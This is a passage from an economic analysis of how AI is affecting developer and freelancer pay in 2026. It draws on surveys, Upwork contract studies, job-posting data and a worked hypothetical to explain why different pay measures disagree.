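Indeed surveyed 2,541 employees and 1,267 employers in India in 2026. People Matters' *New AI hires earn more while existing employees see little pay growth* reports that 66% of the employers said they paid extra to hire people with AI skills. Many put the premium at 11% to 30%, and about a quarter put it at 31% to 50%. But 54% of employees already in AI-exposed roles said their pay had stayed the same or fallen in the past year, including 18% who said it had fallen.

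Prices in India also rose, so people whose pay stayed the same could buy less. The article gives no comparable figure for employees in less exposed jobs, who may have done just as badly. Not all the employees were software developers. People may also forget a small raise more easily than a missed one. Still, the result fits the ADP finding that pay grew slowly for people who stayed with their employers.

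### Prices on freelance platforms

Freelance platforms should show changes in price sooner than payrolls do, because every contract sets a new price and nobody has an existing salary to protect. A client can also give the next small job to an agent without dismissing anyone. Coding is a large category on these platforms, but many of the jobs are short and self-contained, so they are more like the work agents do best than like a developer's whole job.

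Siddiq and Zhang's *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (2026) tests whether clients still value expertise on Upwork, one of the largest freelancing platforms. Its data cover 49,610 freelancers and about 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). Siddiq and Zhang turned each freelancer's profile into numbers for a model, then measured how well the profile and the posted hourly rate predicted demand for that freelancer. They compared how this changed after ChatGPT's release in kinds of work more and less exposed to AI.

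In the kinds of freelance work more exposed to AI, demand fell by about 7%, the predictive value of everything in a freelancer's profile fell by about 7.8%, and price came to matter more. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, more of the work went to cheaper and less experienced freelancers because AI had narrowed the gap between what they and experts could produce. This is the opposite of what the scarcity argument predicts for experts.

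The study measures how well a profile predicts hiring, which is not quite the same as what skill is worth. Freelancers can now use AI to write a polished profile in minutes, so clients may rely on profiles less even if they value skill as much as before. That explanation fits the text of a profile better than it fits ratings and past jobs, which AI cannot easily improve.

Beginners have not done well on Upwork either. *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that entry-level projects fell from nearly 15% of all projects in 2024 to under 9% in 2025. In the first half of 2026 their number fell 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for all projects. This is compatible with Siddiq and Zhang's result, because "entry-level" describes what the client asks for, not who gets the work. Clients may have stopped posting the simplest jobs while becoming less willing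 to pay an expert's rate for the others.

#### Larger budgets and more hours

Projects that involve AI appear to pay much better, but most of the difference in hourly pay disappears when researchers compare similar work. The Upwork Future Workforce Index found that freelancers who do AI-related work earn 34% more an hour than those who don't, according to 9am.works. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, compared AI-related projects with others in the same kind of work and month. It found that fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher but posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher, according to Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026).

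The larger budgets mostly reflect larger projects. Hourly contracts related to AI took about 41% more hours in their first 90 days. If fixed-price projects also took 41% more hours, a 52% larger budget would pay only about 8% more per hour. This is a rough estimate because the 41% and 52% figures come from different sets of contracts. Most of the 34% premium probably arises because freelancers who use AI in their work tend to be in better-paid fields.

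Pay also varies widely within AI-related work. In the first quarter of 2026, the number of Upwork contracts for generative AI and creative production rose 90% from a year earlier, while earnings per contract fell 13%. Earnings from simple work done with AI fell 28%, but earnings from the most complex work combining AI with professional services rose 45%. Upwork takes a fee from these contracts and has an interest in telling freelancers that complex work pays. Still, the rise in contracts alongside lower earnings per contract shows that high demand for a skill does not keep its price up if many people can learn it quickly.

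#### Prices have moved less than the number of jobs

Even on these platforms, clients seem to have posted fewer jobs before they cut prices. GigRadar (2026), a company that sells software to Upwork freelancers, compared postings in the first two quarters of 2026. The number of fixed-price jobs under $500 fell by 12.9%, but their median price barely changed, from $74.90 to $74.62. Hourly jobs at $50 to $74, which GigRadar describes as the senior contractor tier, fell by 19.5%, and those at $75 or more fell by 16.5%. These figures show the change over a single quarter, so some of the fall could be seasonal. They also cover only posted jobs, so they include no price for a $75 task that a client gives to an agent instead.

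Older research on software freelancers has mixed results. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites one study in which web developers completed more tasks and earned more on average after ChatGPT's release, and another in which postings for software and web development fell by 21% compared with manual work. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* describes research on AI-exposed freelancers in general, who had 2% fewer contracts and 5% lower earnings, with larger declines among experienced freelancers. These studies all cover early image generators and chatbots, which could write a function on request but not complete a project.

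### How one company could produce all of these results

The different sources can all be accurate about the same employer. Suppose a hypothetical company had 100 developers in 2022: 20 juniors on $90,000, 50 middle-level developers on $130,000 and 30 seniors on $180,000. Over three years, it gives everyone who stays a total raise of 8%, while prices rise 10%. Ten juniors leave, and the company replaces them with ten seniors on $210,000, more than the $194,400 its existing seniors now earn.

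Average pay at the company rises from $137,000 to about $159,000, a gain of 16%, or 6% after inflation. But the pay of everyone who stayed buys about 2% less than in 2022. If the company advertised for equal numbers of juniors and seniors at the start and only for seniors at the end, its average advertised pay rises from $135,000 to $210,000, or 56%.

A study of job postings would show a boom, while one that followed the same people would show a small loss. Official statistics and an ordinary payroll average would fall somewhere in between. A staff survey would show widespread disappointment. None of these sources would record the shares the company gave its new senior staff, or the work it once sent to freelancers and now gives to agents.

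### Why advertised pay for senior developers has risen

The rise in senior pay in job postings is the best evidence for the scarcity argument, but the rise has several possible causes, with different implications for what happens next.

One explanation is that expertise has become scarce relative to the demand for it, because AI has made good judgment more productive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found some related evidence in employment. The number of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice, even after they adjusted for the share of graduates. But job growth doesn't show that pay rose, and the slow growth in base pay among people who kept their jobs counts against this explanation. Employers may still have rewarded their existing experts with shares, which none of these records would show.

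Senior developers could also become scarce because fewer juniors are gaining the experience to replace them. Duprey reports that Indeed's chief executive described a "vicious cycle" in which employers refuse to train the juniors who could become the seniors they want to hire. This apprenticeship problem cannot explain the pay increases so far, because the juniors firms stopped hiring around 2022 or 2023 would still have only three or four years of experience in 2026.

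Demand for people who build AI systems could also explain the pay premium. According to Indeed Hiring Lab, technology postings that mention AI have diverged from technology postings as a whole since mid-2023. Most measures of exposure group the engineers who build AI products with developers who maintain a company's website. A few very large salaries among the AI engineers could raise the average for the whole group, and the jump at the top of the official pay distribution would fit this explanation. The premium would then reflect current demand for a fashionable speciality and have little to do with the tasks that AI leaves to ordinary developers. Indeed could test this by repeating its pay analysis without the postings that mention AI.

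The last possibility is that demand for technology workers has recovered. Indeed's chief economist, Svenja Gudell, has argued that workers in AI-exposed fields may be the best off, as Fortune (2026) reported in May. However, a general boom should raise both the number of postings and the pay in them, and postings for developers fell steeply after 2022. If the total had halved, the rise in the senior share from 22% to 47% would have left about as many senior postings as before. Much of the fall had little to do with AI. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's research blog, found that postings in exposed occupations began to decline relative to others before ChatGPT, with no clear change in the trend afterwards.
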